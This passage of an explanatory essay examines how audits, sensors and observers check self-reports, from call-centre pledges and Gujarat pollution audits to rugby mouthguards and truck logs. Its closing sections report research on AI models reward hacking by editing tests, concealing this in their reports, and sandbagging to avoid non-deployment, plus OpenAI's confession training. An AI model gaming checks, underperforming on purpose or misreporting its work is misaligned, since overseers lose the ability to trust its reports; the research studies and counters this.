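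To discourage this, the company called back a sample of the people who had supposedly pledged. It counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, the person denied pledging, or the person said they had only wanted information. Each week it told callers and their supervisors about the bad pledges it had found and deducted them from the callers' pay. It seldom punished anyone further, because an honest caller could have a few bad pledges by chance.

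Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few checks the company needed. Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had cut the share of pledges it checked from 25% to 10% at all 16 of its call centres. It now cut the share to 5% at twelve of them. At the other four, it raised the true share back to 25% but reported only some of the results, so it appeared to be checking 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of pledges. Neither callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

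The rate of suspicious pledges at those four centres followed what callers could see. The table compares each apparent rate of checking with the original 25%:

| Pledges the company appeared to check | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 good ones |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 |

The average was about 2 per 100, so an increase of 3.1 is large. The differences between 2%, 5% and 10% are too small to draw conclusions from. Callers seem to have reacted mainly to checks disappearing, which suggests that a low rate of checking may deter nearly as well as a moderate one, as long as people keep seeing somebody get caught.

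The company was checking more pledges than before at these four centres, yet invented pledges became more common where callers saw no sign of the extra checking. As argued in the second section, the d that matters is the one people believe in. Callers could work out the actual d quickly by talking to one another. Nagin and colleagues estimate that a caller who invented four pledges a week would have about a 25% chance of a clean report even if the company checked 10% of pledges. But if three such callers compared notes, the chance that all three reports were clean would be under 2%.

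Not every caller took advantage at the centre where checks seemed to stop. Of the 39 surveyed there, 16 had more suspicious pledges in the second week of the experiment than in the first. But so did 9 of 27 callers at the centre where the apparent rate of checks stayed at 10%, so that count is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that over the whole experiment the typical caller had almost no suspicious pledges, while the worst 5% had several a week.

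For each suspicious pledge that a caller got away with in the first week, Nagin and colleagues found 1.27 more in the second. Some of this must reflect habit, because people who cheat a lot one week will probably do so the next. The figure was 0.7 to 0.8 when they looked at the whole experiment and used only the differences in apparent checking that the company had created. Pledges that went bad through ordinary changes of mind didn't follow the same pattern, which is further evidence that callers were cheating rather than unlucky.

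The survey also asked callers whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Each pledge callers got away with was followed by 0.89 more among those with above-average opinions of the company, and 1.60 more among those with below-average opinions. In the inequality, this looks like a difference in c, since cheating an employer may feel worse if the employer has treated you well. It could also be a difference in personality, because the company didn't randomly assign callers' attitudes or their centres.

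One finding doesn't fit the inequality. Callers who thought they would struggle to find a similar job had more to lose from dismissal than callers who thought they would find one easily, yet they responded more strongly to getting away with a false pledge. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these callers expected to struggle because they had poor self-control.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

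The fundraising company did its own checking and had good reason to want accurate reports, but in many industries the business under inspection hires the inspector. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this arrangement affected pollution reports in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and how a two-year experiment changed them.

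Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent its report to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose the firm and paid it, typically about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). Most plants in the study made textiles, and auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

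The experiment covered 473 plants in and around two cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
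- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without using the results to judge anyone. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Dust from boiler chimneys gives the clearest picture. The table shows the share of readings that were just under the legal limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it:

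| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% of the independent readings were above it. Auditors apparently chose numbers low enough to pass but high enough not to look odd, much as athletes who deliberately underperform on a baseline test do so only modestly to avoid suspicion.

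Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a reading met the limit about 29% of the time. The reforms cut this rate by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

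Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator if their reports were honest. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was below 10%.

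Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the reforms were responsible for the results, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat readings all began at the same time. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every plant in the reformed group got it at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. The reforms may also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and if repeat readings were the only reform, plants could still hire the most lenient auditor they could find.

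The reforms cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of perhaps $7,300, though the benefit figure depends on rough assumptions about the damage pollution does. Nobody knows whether the gains would have lasted, since after a few more years auditors might have learned to bribe the people who repeated their readings.

### Checking the boldest claims most often

The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a random share of readings, regardless of what the auditor had reported. A checker might do better by looking harder at the reports people gain most from faking. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) work out the best way to do this when a check always reveals the truth.

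In one thought experiment, students mark their own home exam, and a teacher can make some of them resit it under supervision. The teacher wants a rule under which no student gains by lying, no honest student gets less than she deserves, and no grade falls below a fixed minimum.

Suppose the teacher sets a cutoff of 50 and a minimum grade of 0. Anyone who reports 50 or less gets 50 without a check. Above 50, the chance of a check rises with the reported score r. It is (r − 50)/r, or 37.5% for a claim of 80 and 50% for a claim of 100. An honest student who resits keeps her grade, and a liar gets 0.

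A person can get 50 for certain by telling the truth. If she claims 80, she has a 62.5% chance of keeping it, and if she claims 100, she has a 50% chance. Either lie gets her 50 on average, so she has no reason to lie.

The drawback is that the teacher gives 50 to students who deserve less. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule with the three properties can beat rules of this kind on both the number of checks and the amount of overgrading. With the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, the teacher could check 20% of students and overgrade by less than 5% of the scale on average.

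The cutoff works like the protections in the previous section. If the teacher raises it to 70, students have less to gain by lying, so the teacher needs to check only 12.5% of those who claim 80. A harsher penalty also reduces the number of checks needed. If the teacher could give liars a grade of −100, a cutoff of 50 would require checking only 17% of students who claim 80.

All this depends on the check being perfect. A student who deserves 80 may score 74 when she resits because she slept badly, and the rule would then give her 0. Meir and colleagues propose a different rule for imperfect checks. The chance of a resit equals the reported score, so a student who claims 60 has a 60% chance of having to resit. She gets her claim plus 25 if she doesn't resit, and twice her resit score, minus 75, if she does.

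A student whose true average is 60 expects a grade of 61 if she reports it honestly, but 52 if she claims 90 or 30. Students therefore do best by reporting honestly, and the teacher never has to decide whether anyone lied. However, if students' abilities are evenly spread, the teacher has to check half of them. The rule is also fair to an honest student only on average, because she can still get a poor grade if she resits on a bad day.

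A club could apply the general idea by believing players who say they are unfit and checking some of those who say they feel excellent. But the model assumes that everybody wants a higher score, so the club would also have to watch for players who falsely claim to be unfit because they dread a hard session.

### Random checks or suspicious cases

Most checkers would rather follow a hunch than choose people at random. Suppose 20 players say they feel fine, 5 of them are hiding something, and the doctor has time to examine 5 players. Ten of the 20 ran less than usual in training, including 4 of the 5 who are hiding something. If the doctor picks 5 of those ten at random, she will examine on average 2 players who are hiding something, compared with 1.25 if she picks at random from all 20.

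Aiming therefore catches more people today. But a player who keeps up her running has no chance of being examined, and once the squad works this out, players with headaches will make sure they keep running. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, show why this matters for an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold. Part of the score comes from official records and part from what applicants say. The agency can check only a limited number of applicants, and anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

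They prove that the agency gives people the least incentive to lie if it never checks a person whose records already show that she qualifies, always checks a claim that can't be true, and spreads the remaining checks evenly over the claims of everyone else who could have gained by lying. If it checked some of these claims more often than others, people would switch to the lies it checked less.

The result assumes that the agency wants to discourage the most tempted person rather than catch as many liars as possible. It also assumes that all lies are equally easy to tell. If players with headaches really can't keep up their running, the doctor loses less by concentrating on those who slow down. Estornell and colleagues found the problem much harder when the agency has a fixed number of benefits to hand out, such as places in a team, because each person's chances then depend on what everyone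 else reports.

Das and colleagues find that an agency does no better by waiting for the reports and then deciding which kinds to check than by fixing audit rates beforehand. They assume, among other things, that the population is so large that no single report changes the overall picture, which is reasonable for a national benefits programme but not for a squad of 25.

Random checks can also measure how much the monitor misses. In the hypothetical league from the second section, the monitor cleared 897 people, 42 of whom were injured, and nobody could tell this from the records. If doctors examined a random 300 of the 897, they would find about 14 injured people and could estimate that the monitor had missed about 42, give or take about 17. The sample would include about 31 people with the pattern of cheerful ratings and few sprints, about 12 of them injured. Software retrained on these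 results would rate the pattern as dangerous instead of safe.

Checks aimed only at people the software has flagged can't be used to estimate total misreporting, because they never reach the people it has wrongly cleared. A league with money for 300 examinations might reserve 100 for a random sample and use the rest on suspicious cases, as long as it keeps the two sets of results separate when it estimates the total.

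### What an audit needs

An audit works only if the evidence still exists when someone checks. The fundraising company could ring a donor within hours, while she still remembered whether she had promised anything. A concussion is harder to check, because a headache that a player hides on Thursday may be gone by Saturday, leaving a doctor little to find. Nobody can establish afterwards what mood a player was in on a given day. Records last longer, so a military doctor can compare a soldier's answer with a diagnosis on file, and a police force can read months-old keystroke logs, though the logs don't show why somebody held down a key.

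The checker must also not share the reporter's interest in the result. A club doctor whose job depends on the coach is in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors. A league could copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning doctors to clubs at random, paying them from a central fund and having other doctors repeat some of their examinations soon afterwards. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were good checkers partly because they never competed to audit the plants they visited.

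Finally, people have to believe that discovery will have consequences. The call-centre workers stopped believing this when they no longer saw their bad pledges deducted, and the people running Gujarat's moderately dirty plants had never had much reason to believe it. A coach may announce a penalty for hiding symptoms, but a defender he needs for a final may doubt that he would apply it to her. If she is sure he won't, F is zero for her, and the club would have to discover half of all hidden headaches, instead of a third, to keep her honest.

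## Measuring with sensors and observers instead of asking

A league can look for the injury directly instead of auditing players' reports. It can use observers beside the pitch, video or a sensor in the player's mouth.

### Spotters and video

Elite rugby union uses all three, as *Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events* (Allan, Tooby and colleagues, 2024) describes. Pitchside medical staff watch the match and replay worrying collisions on video. If they see a definite sign of concussion, they take the player off for the rest of the match. If they only suspect a concussion, the player leaves for a 12-minute assessment and can return if she passes. Doctors examine her again within two hours of the match and a day or two later.

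The NFL, American football's top league, posts athletic trainers high in the stadium as spotters, who can have the game stopped so that a doctor can examine a player. In the NFL's *Transcript Fall League Meeting Health and Safety Media Briefing* (2022), a league doctor lists two signs on video that now count as diagnostic: a seizure or "fencing" posture, in which a player's arms stiffen unnaturally after a blow, and ataxia, a loss of coordination. A player who shows either sign can't return to the game by saying he feels fine.

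Observers miss concussed players who show no visible signs, and some who do show them. According to Allan and colleagues, about 20% of the concussions diagnosed in elite men's rugby go unrecognised until after the match. When reviewers watched the video, they found that two thirds of these players had shown signs at the time. So of every 100 diagnosed concussions, staff catch about 80 during the match, better observers might catch another 13, and about 7 produce no visible signs.

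Those 100 include only the concussions that doctors eventually diagnose. The later examinations also ask about symptoms, so a player who hides a headache from everybody and passes the other tests never enters the count. The true share of missed concussions could be well above 20%.

### What a mouthguard measures

The sensors are used to find some of the players whom observers miss. An instrumented mouthguard fits tightly over the upper teeth, so it moves with the skull. Its accelerometer and gyroscope measure how sharply a collision changes the speed and rotation of the head, and software sends an alert if the peaks reach a threshold. When Allan and colleagues wrote, an alert for a man required both a linear acceleration of 75 g, or 75 times the acceleration of gravity, and a rotational acceleration of 4,500 radians per second squared. For women, the linear threshold was 65 g.

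World Rugby, the sport's governing body, set these thresholds high on purpose. Allan and colleagues, some of whom work for it, examined the alternatives using a season of English club rugby in which 250 men wore mouthguards. They matched the readings to 27 players whom doctors had taken off for an assessment:

| Threshold | Removed players whose impact exceeded it | Other impacts that exceeded it |
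|---|---|---|
| 24.3 g | 89% | 11.3% |
| 4,500 radians per second squared | 41% | 0.5% |
| 75 g | 11% | about 0% |

The lowest threshold would send players off the field too often, although it looks best if the number of impacts is ignored. The men had 38,842 impacts in 1,865 appearances. If 11.3% of these had set off an alert, each player would have had to leave the field more than twice per match on average. At 75 g, hardly any players would leave without good reason, but the sensor would have picked out only 3 of the 27.

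Those percentages describe removals rather than concussions. Doctors had mostly removed these players because of something they saw or heard, whereas the mouthguard is meant to find players who show no signs. Staff now miss 20 of every 100 concussions during the match. If those missed concussions involve forces similar to the ones in the removals, a 75 g threshold would catch about 2 of the 20. This study's data can't be used to check that guess, because they include any unnoticed concussion as an ordinary impact.

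"False alert" can also mean two things. The sensor may register an impact that never happened, perhaps because the player was chewing the mouthguard. *Ready for impact*, a 2022 comparison of four devices, checked recorded impacts against video and confirmed 98%, 94%, 90% and 53% of them. The 94% is for Prevent, whose mouthguard World Rugby later chose. Most of those impacts were far too weak to set off an alert. Alternatively, the sensor may correctly register an impact that left the player unhurt, which matters more to a coach who has lost a player for 12 minutes.

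Neither World Rugby nor the NFL appears to have published a count of healthy players removed after an alert, or of concussions that sensors or spotters found in players who had kept quiet about symptoms. World Rugby could produce both counts fairly easily by recording, for each alert, whether anyone had already seen a sign of concussion, whether the player had mentioned a symptom, and what the doctors concluded two days later. The NFL can't yet produce these counts for sensors, because it uses them for research. *Researchers Find Facemask Impacts are Leading Source of Higher Severity Impacts*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), describes one such study of players from selected teams.

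The readings may also be more accurate for some players than for others. KUST Review's *Smart mouth guards not so smart?* reports a University of Otago finding that almost every commercial system assumes all players have the same head.

### The doctor still has to ask

World Rugby has changed its rules on whether a mouthguard alert requires a full assessment. Under the rules of January 2024, as The Washington Post described them, an alert turned a doctor's tablet red and the player came off to be assessed. In March, after consulting doctors, players and coaches, World Rugby switched to a quick check on the field. The player would leave only if the doctor had concerns, according to its *Instrumented Mouthguard (iMG) update*. By August 2025 the full assessment was mandatory again, according to the BBC's *Flashing mouthguards to indicate HIA at World Cup*. At that year's Women's World Cup, the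 mouthguard itself flashed red, and the referee stopped play when they saw it.

A player who wants to stay on can convincingly say she's fine during a brief check on the field. In a mandatory assessment, saying so isn't enough, because she also has to take tests of coordination and thinking that are harder to bluff.

But the assessment also has to ask about symptoms, because a hard knock doesn't always cause a concussion. World Rugby's *The HAE Outlier Project* (2026) quotes one of its researchers as saying that symptoms are often the best way to tell concussed players from others. The sensor therefore ensures that someone asks about symptoms at the right moment, but the player can still answer falsely.

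World Rugby has removed one way for players to hide symptoms. Its assessment used to compare a player's symptoms with those she had reported before the season, so a player who had claimed frequent headaches in August could pass off a headache in October as normal. A study of 5,879 players found that symptoms reported during an assessment were just as useful without the comparison, and the software no longer makes it.

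The organisation is careful about missing data too. *Beyond protection*, a 2026 review, says that only players who comply with the mouthguard rules can have an in-match assessment, which presumably means that a suspected concussion ends the match for anyone else. World Rugby also runs a newer scheme that adds up each player's moderate impacts over three weeks and tells the club if a man exceeds 36 or a woman exceeds 23. If a player took the field without a valid recording, a model estimates the impacts, so a player who doesn't wear the mouthguard isn't counted as having had none. The total measures exposure rather than harm. Players have little reason to interfere with it, because a high total requires no rest and doesn't affect selection.

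### Truck drivers and the electronic log

American trucking provides a much larger test of replacing people's own records with a machine's. Federal rules have limited truck drivers' working hours since the 1930s, and most drivers of goods vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours before a ten-hour break. For decades they wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government began requiring nearly all of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Regulators had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

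Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested that prediction with data on four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest haulage companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Scott and colleagues used eight of these companies as a control group for small firms, most of which had waited until the devices were compulsory.

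The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that after the devices became mandatory, firms with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on hours but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes didn't fall, and may have risen.

The timing supports the idea that the devices reduced cheating on hours. In EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), Scott and colleagues report that inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the mandate, 8.0% during a few months of light enforcement, and 6.0% once penalties increased. The rate then levelled off, perhaps because inspections are rare enough that some drivers still find cheating worthwhile.

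The evidence on crashes is weaker. Eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of one-truck businesses, and 2018 was a busy year for freight, though the researchers adjusted for shipping volumes. The data also stop less than nine months after the mandate began, but a large reduction in crashes should have appeared by then, and the data show none.

### How the pressure moved to the road

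The mandate changed how the government recorded drivers' hours, but most long-distance drivers still earn more by covering more miles. Suppose a driver gets 60 cents a mile and used to drive 12 hours a day at an average of 55 miles an hour, while recording only 11 hours. She covered 660 miles a day. With an electronic log, she has to stop after 11 hours and 605 miles, so she loses $33 a day. To earn it back, she must average 60 miles an hour. Traffic and junctions still hold her to the same speed as before, so she has to make up the whole difference by driving faster on clear roads.

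In terms of the second section's inequality, the device raised the chance of discovery for one way of protecting her income but not for another. Criminologists call the resulting shift offence displacement. It is particularly unfortunate here because, according to the University of Arkansas, research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. The log doesn't measure fatigue anyway, and would count a driver who had lain awake for ten hours beside a noisy motorway as fully rested.

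Small firms were less able to adapt. A large company can leave a loaded trailer at a customer's warehouse and drive away with another, but a driver with one trailer has to wait while somebody unloads it. Scott and colleagues therefore suggested more flexible rules on hours. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), has since taken steps towards this. Its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) mentions two pilot programmes to study whether drivers are safer when they have more control over their schedules. Pay may also affect safety. Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes research that links higher pay to fewer crashes, but only in some labour markets.

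Later figures don't support the original prediction. About five years after strict enforcement began, FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government couldn't confirm whether the mandate had made roads safer. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, according to Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* (2026), but the devices had already been compulsory for years, so something else probably explains the fall.

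Meanwhile, some people have learned to falsify the electronic log. Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1* quotes an inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which coordinates roadside inspections in North America. He says that some devices let the supplier rewrite a driver's record without leaving a trace, and that employers sometimes force drivers to take part. Drivers have told inspectors of 19-hour days. The employer may therefore be the one who gains from a false log, and a driver who would rather sleep may have no choice.

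Inspectors catch altered logs by checking them against evidence from outside the device. In one case, somebody had shifted a driver's record by three days. The log showed him off duty in Arizona when a receipt showed him buying diesel in Missouri, about 1,300 miles away.

Inspectors ordered 146 drivers off the road for tampering during a three-day inspection drive in May 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026). *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (FleetOwner, 2026) reports 53,271 driver inspections, so inspectors found tampering in about one in 365. The true rate must be higher, because rewritten logs are hard to detect. In November, the regulator removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once, according to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026).

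In the newest study, CVSA's own *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026), companies cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than others. Tired drivers may be part of the reason. But companies that falsify their logs may also neglect brake maintenance, and the cited companies had more vehicles ordered off the road, so the figure can't show how many crashes accurate logs would prevent.

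### Monitoring athletes without their knowledge

Truck drivers know about the box in the cab, but some sports scientists would monitor athletes without telling them. McCall and colleagues, whose interviews appeared earlier, quote Delaney, an advocate of this "invisible monitoring", who defines it as collecting as much information as possible about athletes "without them even knowing you're doing it".

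Delaney's stated aim is to lessen the burden on athletes, and the interviews offer some support. One player didn't want to be asked questions every morning, "like a nagging thing". Another said that a question about soreness made them focus on a hamstring until it felt worse, so asking may change the answer even when the athlete is honest. An athlete who doesn't know that staff are studying her sprint times also has no reason to alter them before a final. This is an advantage over a self-report slider, especially for players with the most to hide.

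McCall and colleagues object that this approach removes the athlete from the process and can leave staff with a lot of data that doesn't reflect how she feels. A slow sprint could be due to a sore calf, a night up with a baby or a dull session, and each calls for a different response. They also argue that invisible monitoring conflicts with what athletes want from monitoring. When it came up with two of the athletes, one said it would make them feel like a robot. The other was furious: "it's my body, I need to know what is going on".

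Two reactions are not much evidence, and neither athlete described having been monitored in this way. Four of the six researchers also declare that their experience with questionnaires has been positive overall. Still, the anger is easy to understand, and the case for secrecy has a practical weakness. If a coach rests a player because of data she didn't know he had, he must either tell her about it or invent another reason. If he never acts on the data, he needn't have collected it. Once the squad finds out, players may start adjusting how they sprint as well as how they fill in the morning form, and their answers on the form will probably become less honest.

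A GPS unit spares athletes effort even when everybody knows about it, because a player only has to wear it. Secrecy is needed only if the aim is to prevent faking, and any benefit ends once somebody tells the player about the measurement.

### Questions to ask before replacing a question

A club that doubts its players' answers on the sleep slider might want to give every player a sensor ring instead. Its staff should ask whether the ring measures the condition they care about or a stand-in for it, whether a player can influence the stand-in, and whether she still has a reason to hide the condition.

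A ring estimates sleep from signals such as pulse and movement, and sleep is itself only an indirect measure of whether a player is fit to train, which is what the coach wants to know. A player can sleep for nine hours and wake up with a fever. The club should therefore keep at least one question on the morning form, just as a rugby doctor asks about headaches after the mouthguard has flashed.

A player can influence a sleep ring's readings by leaving it on its charger after a late night or lending it to someone who goes to bed early. Staff can treat a missing night as unknown instead of normal, and can sometimes check the readings against other evidence, as truck inspectors do with fuel receipts. An employer that does neither can draw the wrong conclusion from its data, as employers did when they counted a jammed key as work.

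The last question is the easiest to forget because a new sensor doesn't address it. If a player can still lose her place on Saturday over a bad night's sleep, she may take a sleeping tablet she doesn't need, which will improve the readings without making her fitter. The club would notice only if it also tracked injuries and performance, much as Scott and colleagues looked at crashes as well as logs. It would do better to promise that a poor reading leads to an easier session and doesn't affect selection. If players believed that promise, many would have answered the slider honestly in the first place.

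## AI models that report on their own conduct

Companies that train AI models also rely on reports from the models they monitor. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, considers it impractical for a person to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand, so a model's own account of what it did is valuable. But training can penalize a model for an honest account. During training, a program gives each of the model's answers a reward, a number meant to measure how good the answer is, and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

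If the reward for a programming task depends on passing some tests, code that tricks the tests gets the same reward as code that works. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking. A model that reports the trick may get less reward than one that doesn't, so training can unintentionally teach models to hide it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's remedy to an "anonymous tip line" through which a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. The trainer knows which model confessed, so the remedy offers immunity rather than anonymity. This immunity covers deliberate violations, unlike the immunity American pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

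### What models admit in their ordinary reports

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured how much models disclose when nobody asks for a confession. They gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be complete only when every test passed. Ozer and Nti counted it as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its code to satisfy the bad one. Each model made 120 attempts and ended each with a report to the user:

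| Model | Attempts with cheating | Share of those reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% |

Ignorance explains little of this silence, because in 97% of the attempts with cheating, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. Two AI models classified the reports. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a subject of the study, so it judged its own conduct. But a classification counted only if both judges agreed, and the second judge came from a company with no model in the study.

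Asking a model beforehand what it would do is even less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' direct predictions of their behaviour and what they did. The predictions understated harmful behaviour. The study tried the statement-counting method that doping researchers used with athletes, but the method did no better where direct questions had failed.

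Ozer and Nti added guidance to the instructions, telling agents to leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. They also told agents that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this guidance, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The guidance made honesty easier, but it also settled which instruction took priority, so some of the earlier cheating may have been a wrong guess about what the user wanted.

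### Confession training step by step

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how researchers trained a version of the model GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misconduct:

1. The model answers a request and earns a reward for the usual qualities, such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A further message asks it for a separate report, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.
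3. A second AI model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
4. Training uses that score to adjust only how the model confesses. The answer keeps the reward it has already earned, whatever the confession admits.

According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers applied this procedure 25% of the time and otherwise trained the model on its tasks as usual.

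The judge doesn't have to establish for certain whether the model broke a rule. If trainers knew that, they could penalise the violation directly. Barak and colleagues see working without certainty as a practical advantage because it lets a company add confessions to all its ordinary training tasks, not only to a few specially built traps.

### Why a judge that is often fooled may be enough

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually earn a model more reward, though they accept that a model able to trick the tests could also trick the judge. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of getting a trick past the tests, so training favours the trick.

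Suppose the judge then accepts 50% of false denials and 80% of true admissions, and each accepted report earns a reward of 1. Admitting the trick earns 0.8 on average and denying it earns 0.5. Training therefore favours admission, as it does whenever the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

The result depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If an admission cancelled the reward for the answer, the model would average 0.8 by admitting the trick and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 by denying it. Training would then favour denial, even though the judge was no worse.

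Barak and colleagues expect true admissions to be easier to verify because the model can point to what it did wrong, whereas a judge has to search a whole answer to confirm that it is clean. They therefore expect the method to work best on flagrant, intentional cheating.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar comparison, though not with confessions. They trained small models to say whether a program was correct. A model that called the program buggy earned a reward r only if it supplied an input that made the program fail, which it managed with probability p when it tried on a buggy program. A model that called the program correct earned a fixed reward b without any check. On a buggy program, being honest had the higher expected reward when p × r was greater than b. One of the models had a p of 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b for honesty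 to be the better choice.

The researchers ran similar tests with logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold ended with almost no honest answers, although in some runs honest answers became rare at first and were still becoming more common when training stopped.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily made two models less likely to recognize correct programs. When p × r was three times b, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. A judge that rewarded admissions more than accurate denials might produce false confessions in the same way.

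Checking the evidence also matters. In four runs on logic puzzles that started slightly below the threshold, honest answers became less common at first, then recovered because the models got better at supplying valid evidence. In four matching runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and honesty almost disappeared. A judge that accepts admissions without checking the evidence may therefore fail even if it accepts them at the right average rate.

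### How well confessions worked

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required word count, whether or not it was true, and the judge caught fewer and fewer wrong answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

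The same weakness in the judge made the answers worse but not the confessions, which is encouraging. However, part of the improvement in the confessions may come from more careful checking. A model that learns to count the words before confessing will report more accurately, even if it was never trying to deceive anyone.

The researchers then tried the trained model on other tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the sensitivity of its confessions (the share of misconduct it confessed) depends on how often it misbehaved. Sensitivity would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 78% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

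Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because false confessions were already rare. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to identify the instruction it had broken and less likely to report being unsure. This makes the reports more useful to a monitor, but the shift from "unsure" to "yes" could as easily come from more careful checking as from greater honesty. A more demanding experiment would start with a model that demonstrably lies in its confessions and test whether the training stops the lying.

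In one test, the model was less likely to confess fully after training. The researchers had told it that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag, much as athletes do on baseline tests. When they read the transcripts, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. That omission matters to a monitor because a deliberate wrong answer and an honest mistake call for different responses.

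OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty does little to prevent such cases, just as promising immunity does little to make a player report a concussion she hasn't recognised.

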